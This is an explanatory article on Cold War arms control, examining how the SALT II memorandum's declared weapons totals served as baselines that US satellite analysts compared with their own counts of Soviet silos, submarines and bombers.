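# The SALT II and START I data bases: declared weapons inventories as baselines for satellite checking

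## Why does a satellite count need a declared figure to compare with?

The SALT II and START I data bases are inventories of long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union drew up for arms control treaties, the first in 1979 and the second in 1991. SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. In each data base, both governments stated how many weapons of certain kinds they held on a given date. These figures are declared baselines with which the other side can compare later observations and changes.

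The United States and the Soviet Union could each make a rough estimate of the other's forces without relying on its word. Both had photographed each other's territory from orbit since the early 1960s, and by the end of that decade, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, American intelligence reports expressed high confidence in their counts of Soviet missiles. The first agreement to limit these weapons, in 1972, was reached without a Soviet figure for land-based missiles. The arguments that followed partly explain why the later treaties had data bases.

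### Missiles, bombers and launchers

The treaties dealt mainly with three kinds of weapon. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies from a launcher on land, in those years nearly always a silo, a hardened vertical shaft in the ground. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) flies from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is an aircraft with the range to attack one country from the other. In 1972 the negotiators defined an ICBM as a land-based missile with a range greater than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union.

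For missiles, both governments counted launchers because satellites could see them more easily than the missiles themselves or their warheads. A silo takes a long time to dig and then stays where it is. A submarine spends months in a shipyard, and the number of tubes in its hull does not change from week to week. But a missile fits inside a shed, and a warhead is hidden under the nose cone.

Launcher counts are a poor measure of destructive power, and by 1972 they were becoming a worse one. The United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each with its own target. The staff of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, calculated in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that MIRVs would increase the warheads on Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBM, from about 1,100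 to about 2,100, while the number of silos stayed the same. Washington had proposed limits on testing and deploying MIRVs. Moscow preferred limits on producing and deploying them but refused on-site inspection, without which, in the staff's view, nobody could verify a production limit.

At a closed hearing in November 1977, Senator John Glenn said that a missile might release four or five warheads in a test while its dispenser had room for 50 or 75, and American observers would not know. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance replied that using an untested system would be a terribly big risk, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). His answer is reasonable as an account of what a cautious general would do, but it does not establish how many warheads the missile carries.

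SALT II avoided the problem with a counting rule, described in a treaty history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Once a party had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. Once a launcher had held or fired such a missile, every launcher of its type counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles. An analyst then only had to recognise the type. The rule led to some overcounting, since it applied even to types that a party had also tested with single warheads.

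### The right to look

The treaties use the term "national technical means of verification", or NTM, for watching from outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* lists photographic satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance as examples, and notes that both countries would run these systems with or without a treaty. The vague term was useful in 1972, when neither government publicly discussed its spy satellites.

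The 1972 Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that covered offensive weapons, contained three undertakings on checking compliance. Each party would use its own NTM to check. Neither would interfere with the other's NTM, and the State Department (1972) gave the example of interfering with a satellite in orbit. Neither would use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded the checking, though neither had to change its current practices of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul.

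The word "deliberate" and the exception left plenty of room for argument. From 1973 the United States put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over Minuteman silos during modernisation work, four to twelve at a time, for ten days to four weeks each. The Soviet Union called this concealment. The United States said the shelters kept the weather out, then cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. In early 1977 the United States complained about a large net over a test silo in the Soviet Union. Moscow denied that the agreement applied, but later removed the net. A State Department account of July 1979, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), describes both episodes. The department published it while the administration was asking the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had good reason to present old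 disputes as settled.

### A freeze without a Soviet total

These provisions protected satellite observation but gave analysts no number of silos to expect. The Interim Agreement supplied no such number for ICBMs, and the Soviet Union never had to state how many silos it had. The agreement's first article, in the text reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), bound the parties "not to start construction of additional fixed land-based" ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. To enforce this rule, each side had to compare its own photographs from around that date with its own later ones, and a new excavation in the later set would be grounds for a complaint.

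The Soviet total that people quoted was therefore an American estimate. A US government commentary printed with the text lists 1,054 American ICBMs and "an estimated 1,618" Soviet ones, operational and under construction. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (1972), William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation and a critic of the agreement, told senators that it allowed the Soviet Union "by our calculations" something over 1,600. A paper circulated in NATO (1973) gave 1,618 as the Soviet "ceiling", although the figure appears nowhere in the agreement.

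It was also only one of three defensible figures. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers on 1 October 1972 at 1,527, including 120 at two sites whose missiles may have been meant for targets in Europe. Without those 120, the total is 1,407. The choice of figure depends on whether unfinished silos count and whether a launcher's presumed target matters, and an analyst can't resolve either question from a satellite photograph.

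Submarines needed different treatment because the agreement let the Soviet fleet grow in exchange for scrapping older launchers, and such a trade needs a starting point. A protocol set the Soviet starting point at 740 launchers on nuclear-powered submarines. Above that number, each new launcher had to replace an old one, up to a limit of 950. The American threshold was 656 and the limit 710. The negotiators still looked for ways to avoid a declaration. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, the American side suggested one solution in May 1972, which was that "we don't say anything about the number of submarines you now have" and tie the next submarine built to the retirement of old missiles.

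Disputes over ICBMs went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US–Soviet body that handled compliance questions. Several were about what an object was rather than whether anyone had seen it. In 1973 American analysts spotted additional silos of a different design at a number of Soviet launch sites. If these were launchers, they broke the freeze. The Soviet side replied that they were hardened launch-control posts. The United States eventually agreed, but did not close the matter until early 1977. A prior list of launchers and control posts at each site would have put the Soviet answer on record from the start, though someone would still have had to check it.

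The Soviet Union had a similar question about whether 177 American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, all out of service by the end of 1966, had been dismantled or were merely idle. The United States held that the agreement did not cover these launchers, but supplied some information on their condition. The discussion stopped in mid-1975.

A third quarrel was over missile size. The agreement barred the parties from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but they did not agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced its own definition on the day of signature, and the Soviet delegation did not accept it. When the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-19, a missile much larger than the light ICBMs before it, the United States could object but could not call it a violation. The parties did not agree on a limit for light ICBMs until SALT II, which used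 launch weight and throw-weight, the load that a missile can carry.

### Permitted, declared, observed

A declaration lets an analyst compare three numbers: the treaty limit (say, 100 launchers for each side), the number the other party declares, and the number observed.

A declared figure is useful mainly because it can reveal a discrepancy even when the satellite count is within the treaty limit. Suppose satellites find 99 launchers and the limit is 100. Without a declaration, there is no reason to question the count. But if the other party has declared 96, there are three launchers to explain. They may be undeclared, or analysts may have mistaken other structures for launchers, as could have happened with the control posts of 1973. The two sides may also be using different definitions or counting on different dates. The declaration alone does not show which explanation is correct.

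If a satellite search finds only 93 launchers when 96 are declared, it may have missed three real ones because of cloud, a construction cover or an analyst's mistake. In that case, it could miss undeclared launchers just as easily. Or the declaring party may have padded its figure, for instance to take credit later for scrapping launchers that never existed.

A declaration of 104 is simpler. The party has admitted the excess, so a satellite has nothing to discover, and the remaining question is when the surplus will be removed. A similar case arose in early 1976. The Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers in exchange for new submarine tubes, and the United States could see that the Soviets would miss the deadline. Before the United States raised the matter, the Soviet Union acknowledged that work on 41 of the launchers was unfinished. It promised to finish by 1 June and to send no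 more replacement submarines on sea trials until then, and it did both.

A satellite count can match the declared total even when the declaration is wrong. Suppose a party declares 96 launchers and satellites find 96, but three of the declared launchers no longer exist and three of the observed ones were never declared. The totals agree despite six errors in the declaration. Only a list that gives each launcher's location would expose them. START I had such a list, but the SALT II data base was a single page of totals.

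### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be incorrect, if something it states is false, or incomplete, if it omits something it should contain. An observer tests correctness by checking each item on the list. Completeness is far harder to test, because the observer has to search everywhere else and may find nothing only because the search was poor.

Both faults occurred under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the other half of SALT I, which restricted defences against missiles. In 1974 the Soviet Union notified the United States that it had dismantled its surplus test launchers according to the agreed procedures. The United States had information that several had not been dismantled fully in line with those procedures. The launchers were already out of action and had no military importance, but the notice was incorrect. The United States raised the matter to make clear that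 it expected more care in future.

The example of completeness concerns ABM test ranges. Shortly before the signing in 1972, the American delegation handed over its own list of both countries' ranges. The Soviet side, in the State Department's account, "neither confirmed nor denied the accuracy or completeness" of the list and suggested that NTM would prevent any misunderstanding. In October 1975 a new radar appeared on the Kamchatka peninsula, which was not on the list. Moscow said that a range had existed there all along. The Soviet Union had not declared its ranges, so it had made no false declaration. The two sides eventually agreed that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, were the only Soviet ABM test ranges, a claim of completeness that later photographs could disprove.

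Neither government expected proof that nothing was missing. The usual American standard was to detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. In February 1978 the executive branch argued in a report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that uncertainty would help deter cheating. American analysts rated a chance of detection slightly below 50 per cent as "low confidence", it said, but a Soviet planner thinking of cheating would probably see it as high risk. That may have been right, but it was a guess about Soviet caution by an administration that had a treaty to defend.

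### From SALT I to START I

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, including the five-year Interim Agreement, on 26 May 1972. President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. The United States never ratified it. Carter asked the Senate to delay debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but each government said it would observe the limits as long as the other did. That political commitment lasted until 26 May 1986, when President Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer govern American decisions about forces. The two countries signed START I in 1991, and it was in force from December 1994 until 5 December 2009.

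## What did the 1979 SALT II memorandum declare, and in what sense was it agreed?

With SALT II, both governments put totals for their own forces on paper. They did so in a Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), a single page that the heads of the two delegations signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, the day Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty. FAS (1979), the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text, gives these figures for 1 November 1978:

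| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, all kinds | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| ICBM launchers, fixed | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| ICBM launchers, MIRVed | 550 | 576 |
| SLBM launchers, all kinds | 656 | 950 |
| SLBM launchers, MIRVed | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Bombers fitted for cruise missiles with a range over 600 km | 0 | 0 |
| Bombers fitted for ASBMs and nothing else | 0 | 0 |
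| ASBMs, all kinds | 0 | 0 |
| ASBMs, MIRVed | 0 | 0 |

An ASBM is an air-to-surface ballistic missile, which a bomber carries and releases in flight. Neither side had any, but the treaty limited them in case either built any.

### Adding up the table

The ten lines overlap, so the sum of a whole column means nothing. Fixed ICBM launchers are part of all ICBM launchers, and since the first two lines are equal, neither side listed any mobile ones. The MIRV lines and the line for cruise-missile bombers are also subsets of other lines. The total that the treaty limited consists of ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and ASBMs:

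- United States: 1,054 + 656 + 574 + 0 = 2,284
- Soviet Union: 1,398 + 950 + 156 + 0 = 2,504

President Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 on ceilings of 2,400 overall and 1,320 for MIRV systems, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The final treaty, reproduced in NTI's *SALT II* (1979), kept the 2,400 ceiling from entry into force and lowered it to 2,250 from 1 January 1981. The Soviet Union was therefore 104 above the 2,400 ceiling and 254 above the 2,250 ceiling. It would have had to dismantle the first 104 within three months of entry into force if it chose bombers, four months for ICBM launchers and six for SLBM launchers. The other 150 would have had to be dismantled by the end of 1981.

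The United States was 116 below the first ceiling but 34 above the second, so it too would have had to make cuts. Before the signing, Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* had put American forces at about 2,150 deployed systems and concluded that the Pentagon could add weapons under the treaty. The gap of 134 is probably because the treaty counted weapons in reserve, in storage, in mothballs and under repair as well as operational ones, while Time counted what the United States "deploys".

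### The figures for signing day

On 18 June each side also gave the other a separate statement of its forces on that date. The American statement differed from the November table in two lines, with 573 heavy bombers instead of 574, and three of them now equipped for long-range cruise missiles. The Soviet statement also differed in two lines, with MIRVed ICBM launchers up from 576 to 608 and MIRVed SLBM launchers up from 128 to 144, but the total remained 2,504.

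In seven and a half months the Soviet Union had added 48 MIRVed launchers without increasing its overall number of launchers, so a table with only the main totals would have shown no change. On land, the total stayed at 1,398, which suggests that it had converted 32 existing silos. At sea, either 16 new tubes replaced 16 older ones in the count, or the Soviet navy refitted tubes it already had.

Three separate ceilings applied to MIRVed weapons, each containing the one before:

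| What the ceiling covered | Ceiling | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRVed ICBM launchers | 820 | 550 | 608 |
| The above, plus MIRVed SLBM launchers and MIRVed ASBMs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| The above, plus bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |

Neither side was near a ceiling. The United States was closest to the limit of 1,200, with room for 154 more launchers, and the Soviet Union was closest to the limit of 820, with room for 212. If the Soviet Union had kept converting silos at the pace of those months, it would have reached 820 in the second half of 1983, more than two years before the treaty expired. The United States had wanted a limit slightly below 820. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Secretary of State Vance confirming to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko,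 that the United States sought a limit of 800 on land-based MIRVed missiles. Gromyko began his reply with the condition that the question of Soviet heavy missiles be dropped.

The figure of 608 counts the launchers that the treaty classed as MIRVed, whether or not they held MIRVed missiles. A silo under conversion counted once the work clearly showed that it was meant for a MIRVed missile, possibly well before the missile arrived. The treaty also placed every ICBM launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, under the MIRV ceilings. An analyst had to apply these rules before comparing an observed number with the declared one.

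### "Agree" and "declare"

The two parties agreed on the figures in the memorandum, while each side declared its own figures in the June statements. In the memorandum, the parties "agree that as of November 1, 1978 there existed" the listed numbers. In its June statement, the United States "declares" that it "possesses" certain forces, and the Soviet statement follows the same form. The heads of delegation, Ralph Earle for the United States and Viktor Karpov for the Soviet Union, both signed the memorandum, in English and Russian. Each signed only his own side's statement, and Earle handed his to Karpov.

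The November figures are agreed data, whereas the June figures were only supplied by one party. By signing the memorandum, the United States accepted that the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers on 1 November 1978, and it could not later argue for a starting figure of 1,410 without contradicting what it had signed. It made no such commitment about the 608 MIRVed launchers in the Soviet June statement.

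None of the documents explicitly ranks the two kinds of figure, but other clauses support this reading. The treaty identifies "the agreed data base" with the memorandum alone, and the memorandum required the parties to update "the above agreed data" when the treaty entered into force. Neither clause mentions the June statements, so the next agreed figures would have come from a new joint update.

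The two governments probably used both agreed figures and one-sided statements because agreeing on common numbers took time, and their forces changed meanwhile. By the day of signature, the agreed Soviet figures were already out of date by 48 MIRVed launchers. A one-sided statement could give the current figures without reopening the agreed ones.

Agreeing on the data also did not verify it. The memorandum records that the parties "considered" the data but does not describe how either had tested the other's numbers. Each side relied on its own satellites and analysts for that.

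### How Moscow came to supply figures

In 1972 the Soviet Union declared neither its ICBM launchers nor its missile-defence test ranges. The SALT II talks began that November, and the United States soon asked for more data. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* (1975) shows the draft as it stood on 13 November 1975. One American proposal in it was that the two sides exchange the numbers of weapons limited by the agreement, by category, at the first meeting of their joint commission after the agreement took effect, and then twice a year.

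The proposal was still in square brackets. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, explained the system in an oral history interview, ADST's *Ambassador Ralph Earle, II* (1998). The drafters wrote out the language they agreed on and bracketed the rest, with a small 1 for an American proposal and a 2 for a Soviet one. A note in the 1975 draft adds that the Soviet drafters had first wanted to put the American text inside the paragraph on voluntary information. On 28 August they allowed it a separate paragraph, still in brackets. Their first choice suggests that they regarded providing a Soviet total as voluntary rather than obligatory.

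Definitions were also an obstacle, because a government can't state how many MIRVed launchers it has until both sides accept what counts as one. In 1975 the Americans wanted to treat a missile as MIRVed if its type had flown with MIRVs even once. On instructions from Moscow, the Soviet delegation rejected that definition, and a whole American protocol on counting MIRVs, as "unacceptable". The 1979 treaty nevertheless had a rule very close to the American one, and the MIRV lines of the table depend on it.

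The American text in 1975 counted the Backfire, a newer Soviet bomber, as a heavy bomber. The 1979 definition left it out, so the Soviet figure of 156 heavy bombers includes no Backfires. If the definition had included them, the Soviet total would have exceeded 2,400 by more than 104. Instead, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement about the aircraft two days before the signing and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty.

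Earle's account helps explain why one page of numbers took so long. The delegations held two formal meetings a week, at which each read out a prepared statement, often on different subjects. A reply to a proposal could take months. Once Earle opened a private meeting by accepting a Soviet paragraph, and the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, still found the relevant note and read out the reasons Earle should accept it. The Americans tried to set up separate panels on definitions and on verification, but the Soviet side would not take part, so everything went to the drafting group. Earle and Karpov began meeting constantly and fixing an agenda in advance only in the last six months. Earle believed that both sides wanted a fair treaty but trusted each other so little that they dissected every proposal.

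The 1975 proposal would have required numbers only after the treaty was in force. By June 1979 the Soviet Union had gone further, supplying them for the signing and signing a joint table. The drafts do not show why it changed its mind or when it first provided figures. Some of the bargaining took place above the level of the delegations. Earle estimated that he knew about 36 per cent of what passed through Kissinger's private channel with the Soviet leadership, though he was much better informed under Vance.

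### Keeping the table current

Under Article XVII of SALT II, the parties were to "maintain by category the agreed data base" in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that had handled the SALT I complaints. They would also use the commission to consider questions about compliance, volunteer information, discuss unintended interference with satellites, and settle procedures for dismantling weapons. An agreement of 21 December 1972 had established the commission, and Earle, then a Philadelphia lawyer advising the delegation, was asked to draft its charter.

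Under an agreed statement attached to Article XVII, the parties would notify each other at each regular session of changes in the memorandum's ten categories and consider them. For example, if the Soviet Union had converted ten more silos to launch MIRVed ICBMs since the last session, its representatives would report that its total of such launchers had risen from 608 to 618. The Americans would compare this with their own count and could ask about any difference. If they were satisfied, 618 would become the figure for the next comparison. If not, the two sides could go on arguing, because the article provided no arbiter or vote to settle the matter.

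The parties also had to report at least twice a year on dismantling and conversion, both completed and in progress. In 1975 the United States had wanted these reports to include plans for the following six months. The final text does not require this, so a satellite analyst would have had less warning of where to look.

The treaty never entered into force, so the duties to update the November figures and to report changes at the commission's sessions never became binding. The limits remained in effect only as a political commitment. According to FAS, President Reagan renewed it in June 1985 on condition that the Soviet Union showed the same restraint and actively pursued arms reductions in Geneva. The two sides could have exchanged new totals voluntarily while the commitment lasted, but it is uncertain whether they did. The June 1979 statements are the last figures in the treaty's documents.

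### Was the table worth having?

Washington arguably learned nothing new from the table. The leaders had chosen the main ceiling in 1974, more than four years before the two sides agreed on the figures to measure against it. Newspapers had published rough totals, and Time magazine expected the Soviet Union to have to cut about 300 weapons, not far from the 254 implied by the memorandum. The SALT I numbers also gave a close estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers. The United States estimated that there were 1,618 in 1972, and SALT I let Moscow trade up to 210 old launchers for new submarine tubes. If Moscow traded in 210 land-based launchers, 1,408 would remain, ten more than the declared figure.

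A more general reason is that a government will sign a joint figure only if it is already fairly sure of it, so agreed data is unlikely to surprise the side that accepts it. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation as the talks neared their end, reported that some observers thought verifiability might be the most important test of the whole agreement. But the table could not reassure anyone who distrusted the satellites. If American intelligence had missed some silos, a Soviet figure that also omitted them would have seemed to confirm the mistake.

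But a shared starting figure is useful even when it contains no new information, and the memorandum's figure ruled out a later dispute over how many weapons Moscow had to scrap. In 1972 there had been three defensible totals for Soviet ICBM launchers. If that ambiguity had lasted until 1981, Moscow could have accepted the ceiling of 2,250 and still disputed the size of its cut. For example, excluding the 120 launchers whose missiles may have been meant for Europe would have reduced the required cut from 254 to 134.

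The treaty dealt with other old disputes in the same way. It explicitly excluded the 177 disused American Atlas and Titan I launchers that the Soviet Union had asked about under SALT I. The Soviet Union also had 18 launchers at the Tyura-Tam test range, built for missiles that could put a warhead into partial orbit. The treaty required it to dismantle 12 of them and allowed it to convert the other six for testing.

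The second argument seems stronger. The table was of little use as intelligence but quite useful as a settlement of what both sides would count. It settled this for only one date, though, and every later figure would have depended on reports that the parties never became obliged to make. Joint acceptance also had a drawback, because if the United States had later found ten silos that predated November 1978, it would have had to challenge a number it had signed.

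### What the table left out

The memorandum does not count warheads. The treaty text gives the largest number of re-entry vehicles tested on each MIRVed missile, but the table does not divide the launchers among these missiles. For the three Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs, the maximum was four for the RS-16, six for the RS-18 and ten for the RS-20. At these maximums, the 608 launchers could hold anywhere from 2,432 warheads, if all held RS-16s, to 6,080, if all held RS-20s.

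The American land-based figure is easier to interpret, because the Minuteman III was the only American ICBM with MIRVs. The United States had tested the missile with seven re-entry vehicles but stated that it had deployed none with more than three. The 550 launchers therefore held at most 1,650 warheads if the statement was true, and up to 3,850 if each missile could carry the number tested.

The memorandum generally does not identify missile types. The treaty barred both sides from converting light ICBM silos into heavy ones, the dispute left over from SALT I, yet none of the ten lines gives the number of heavy ICBM launchers. The Soviet Union also had 31 Myasishchev aircraft in service as tankers, and the treaty required it to give them visible features showing that they could not do a bomber's job. The memorandum does not break down its figure of 156 bombers by aircraft type, so a reader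 cannot tell whether it includes these tankers.

Missiles outside launchers do not appear either. The treaty limited stocks at launch sites to one missile per launcher and barred rapid-reload systems, but neither side declared how many missiles it had in depots, factories or repair shops. The table would have been the same whether a force with 1,398 launchers had 1,500 missiles or 3,000.

Launchers for testing and training were outside the main ceiling, and the treaty forbade only a "significant increase" in their number, defined as 15 per cent or more. This rule was hard to apply because the memorandum has no starting figure for them. A party with 40 such launchers could add five, for example, but a party with 30 could not.

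Finally, the table gives no locations. The treaty barred both sides from relocating fixed ICBM launchers. To check compliance, an analyst needed to know where each silo had stood at the start, but the memorandum gave only a Soviet total of 1,398.

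## How were the SALT II figures checked from above?

The Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers as of November 1978 but did not say where any of them were. To check the number, American analysts needed their own list, which they had built silo by silo from satellite photographs over more than a decade.

### From film to table

The satellites of that period took photographs on film and returned it to Earth in capsules. At first two American types divided the work, according to The Space Review. CORONA photographed large areas at low resolution so that analysts could find new sites. GAMBIT photographed a few of those sites in enough detail for analysts to estimate, for example, a missile's range. HEXAGON, which first flew in June 1971, took over the search from CORONA and produced much sharper pictures. It carried four capsules and returned about one a week during a mission.

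The broad search mattered because close-up photographs of known sites could not reveal unknown ones. In 1968 American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. According to a CIA history, the analysts could be so definite because they believed CORONA would have photographed any new complex. Their conclusion therefore depended on how complete the satellite's coverage was that year.

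Photo-interpreters in Washington examined the film, and analysts combined their findings with other intelligence, such as the radio signals that missiles sent to the ground during test flights. The results went into running tables. One declassified set, the CIA's *Status of Soviet Strategic Offensive Forces* (1975), gives the position on 1 February 1975, using information received up to 21 January:

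| Soviet ICBM launchers | Total | Operational | Off-line | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-7 and SS-8 | 209 | 175 | 34 | 0 |
| SS-9 | 282 | 264 | 18 | 0 |
| SS-11 | 990 | 910 | 80 | 0 |
| SS-13 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| SS-X-18 | 26 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| SS-X-19 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All types | 1,607 | 1,459 | 132 | 16 |

The names are American, and the X marks a missile that was new or still in development. The Soviet Union called the SS-18 the RS-20 and the SS-19 the RS-18. Of the 132 off-line launchers, 98 were silos that the Soviet Union was converting or modernising, and 34 were old, unprotected SS-7 launchers that were out of use but not yet dismantled.

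The same tables contain two other totals, 1,591, which leaves out the 16 SS-X-18 silos under construction, and 1,698, which adds 91 launchers for testing and training to 1,607. SALT II counted launchers under conversion but not those for testing and training, so 1,607 is the figure to compare with a declaration. The 91 is also useful as a starting figure for test and training launchers, which the SALT II memorandum lacked.

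The last step was review by several agencies. In October 1976 a working group on SALT monitoring drafted a memorandum on old Soviet launchers, the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976). The strategic arms limitation (SAL) steering group approved it, and George Bush, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), sent it to the Verification Panel of the National Security Council. Copies went to the Defense and State Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the arms control agency and Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that intelligence agencies reported what the Soviet Union was doing, political officials decided whether to call it a violation, and the president chose which cases to raise.

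### The price of extra coverage

Before the SALT I talks opened in 1969, the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, estimated how much work treaty monitoring would add. According to The Space Review, the office was planning an average of four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year. In the worst case, a treaty would raise this to six of each, at an extra cost of $96 million for HEXAGON and $48 million for GAMBIT. More small satellites for intercepting radar signals would add $8 million to $28 million.

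These sums are a poor guide to the cost of checking the SALT II table, because the extra HEXAGON missions were for searching built-up areas for mobile anti-missile launchers and the extra GAMBIT missions were for naval targets. The existing plan apparently already covered counting silos. In April 1972 the office finished a computer study of treaty monitoring that assumed no increase in launches, and warned that monitoring the treaty might reduce coverage of other targets.

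The people who ran the satellites were also less confident in them than the negotiators were. One officer wrote of the need to moderate the "patent optimism" about verification in the studies Washington was preparing for the talks.

### What a photograph could settle

Silos were the easiest things to count, but a photograph did not always show what a silo was for. In early 1975 the CIA knew of 28 special silos, eight complete and 20 under construction, which it thought were probably for command and control. They were evidently the kind the Soviet Union had described as launch-control posts. The CIA left them out of its total of 1,607 but could not rule out that each would hold a missile.

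The CIA could count submarines once they were afloat. It gave exact numbers for the 34 Y-class boats, with 16 missile tubes each, and the ten D-class boats in service, with 12 each. For the 14 to 16 boats still on the building ways, it could give only a range of 216 to 256 tubes. It expected a lengthened D-class boat to carry 18 or 20, but the larger D-class boats it reported on in 1976 had 16. The total covered by SALT I, including tubes on unfinished boats, was between 932 and 972, and the Soviet limit was 950. SALT II reduced this uncertainty by counting a new submarine's launchers only from the start of sea trials, when the boat was out in the open.

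Different versions of the same bomber were hard to tell apart. The CIA listed 105 Tupolev-95s and 35 Myasishchevs as strike aircraft, and roughly 50 more Myasishchevs as tankers, but noted that a Myasishchev could be configured as a bomber in about eight hours. In November 1977 Senator John Glenn asked Secretary of State Cyrus Vance how anyone would know which bombers carried cruise missiles, since those aircraft looked the same as the others. Vance suggested designating the aircraft, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the exchange with parts of his answer deleted.

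The treaty, in the text reproduced by NTI, required aircraft that were counted differently to look different. An aircraft of a bomber type was left out of the count only if its visible features showed that it could not perform a bomber's mission. The rule for cruise missiles on existing types of heavy bomber was looser, since any external difference was enough, whether or not it affected what the aircraft could carry. This made counting possible, but the count then depended partly on each side marking its own aircraft honestly.

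MIRVed missiles were the hardest category, because the treaty's rule of counting by type depended on a series of inferences. Analysts first had to establish from flight tests that a missile carried MIRVs, then work out which kind of launcher it used, and finally count the launchers of that kind. For the first step, they relied on ground stations, ships, aircraft and, from June 1970, a satellite called RHYOLITE to record the missile's signals. Even with good recordings, they could disagree. The CIA reported in its 1972 estimate that American agencies had argued for several years over whether one version of the SS-9, which released three warheads, could aim them separately.

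Several clauses of SALT II protected this chain. The treaty barred both sides from concealing which launcher a missile used in tests, and from putting shelters over silos if they impeded verification. After it took effect, newly built or converted launchers for MIRVed missiles had to look different from other launchers. Each side could encrypt its test signals unless this impeded verification. That clause was awkward to enforce because, to complain about a missing signal, the United States would have had to reveal that it could receive the others and needed this one. Graybeal expected such discussions to be among the most sensitive under the treaty.

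### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The rule that launchers must look different did not apply to conversion programmes under way when the treaty was signed. This left a problem at two missile complexes in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

In October 1972 the CIA counted 120 launchers there for the SS-11, a light ICBM without MIRVs. It had also found 60 new silos, built to the smaller of two new designs. It was unsure whether they would hold a new light missile then under development or the SS-11 Mod 3, whose three warheads could not be aimed separately. The evidence pointed to the Mod 3, at least initially.

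By February 1975 the 60 new silos held the Mod 3. The Soviet Union had also finished converting 40 of the older SS-11 silos at the two complexes for the SS-19, which carried MIRVs. The CIA thought the 60 new silos might eventually receive the SS-19 as well. The two complexes therefore had missiles with and without MIRVs, and some silos could switch from one kind to the other.

SALT II counted every ICBM launcher in the two areas towards the MIRV ceilings, whichever missile it held. The treaty does not give a reason, but it was probably that the launchers looked too much alike from above. Analysts had watched the new silos being built and still could not tell from the design which missile they were for.

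The rule put Moscow at a disadvantage, because if the arrangement of early 1975 had lasted until the treaty took effect, 60 launchers without MIRVs would have counted toward the ceiling of 820. But nobody would have had to argue about individual silos, since an American analyst needed only to find and count the launchers in the two areas.

### Watching old launchers come down

The dismantling of old Soviet launchers in the mid-1970s set analysts a different task. They had to establish that something was gone.

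In July 1974 the two sides agreed on procedures, which the CIA quoted in its 1976 memorandum, for scrapping the launchers that new submarine tubes replaced under SALT I. Work on the old launchers had to begin by the day the replacement submarine started sea trials, and finish within four months. At a silo, crews had to dismantle or destroy the door, its rails, the exhaust ducts, the launch tube and the headworks, and remove the dismantled parts. They then had to leave the hole open for six months before filling it with earth. At an unprotected site they had to make an area of the launch pad at least 20 metres across unusable and remove the fuel tanks. The procedures were meant to ensure that satellites could detect any attempt to bring a launcher back into use, and that restoring one would take nearly as long as building a new one.

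When the first 51 launchers were due to be dismantled, about 1 March 1976, the Soviet Union had completely dismantled only eight. On 1 June it notified the United States that it had finished dismantling all 51 in accordance with the procedures. By 28 September it claimed to have dismantled 61 and to be dismantling another 34.

The CIA's latest photographs did not fully support these claims. The agency calculated that 67 launchers should have been completely dismantled by early October, and it accepted that at least 39 had been. Work was essentially finished at the sites of another 20, but equipment or dismantled parts were still lying there. The combined total of 59 is close to the Soviet claim of 61 if the test is whether the launchers could still fire, but the photographs confirmed only 39 as dismantled under the agreed procedures.

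This also qualifies the State Department's account of 1979, in which the Soviet Union finished the first 51 by 1 June as promised. Four months later, the CIA could not confirm that many under the procedures.

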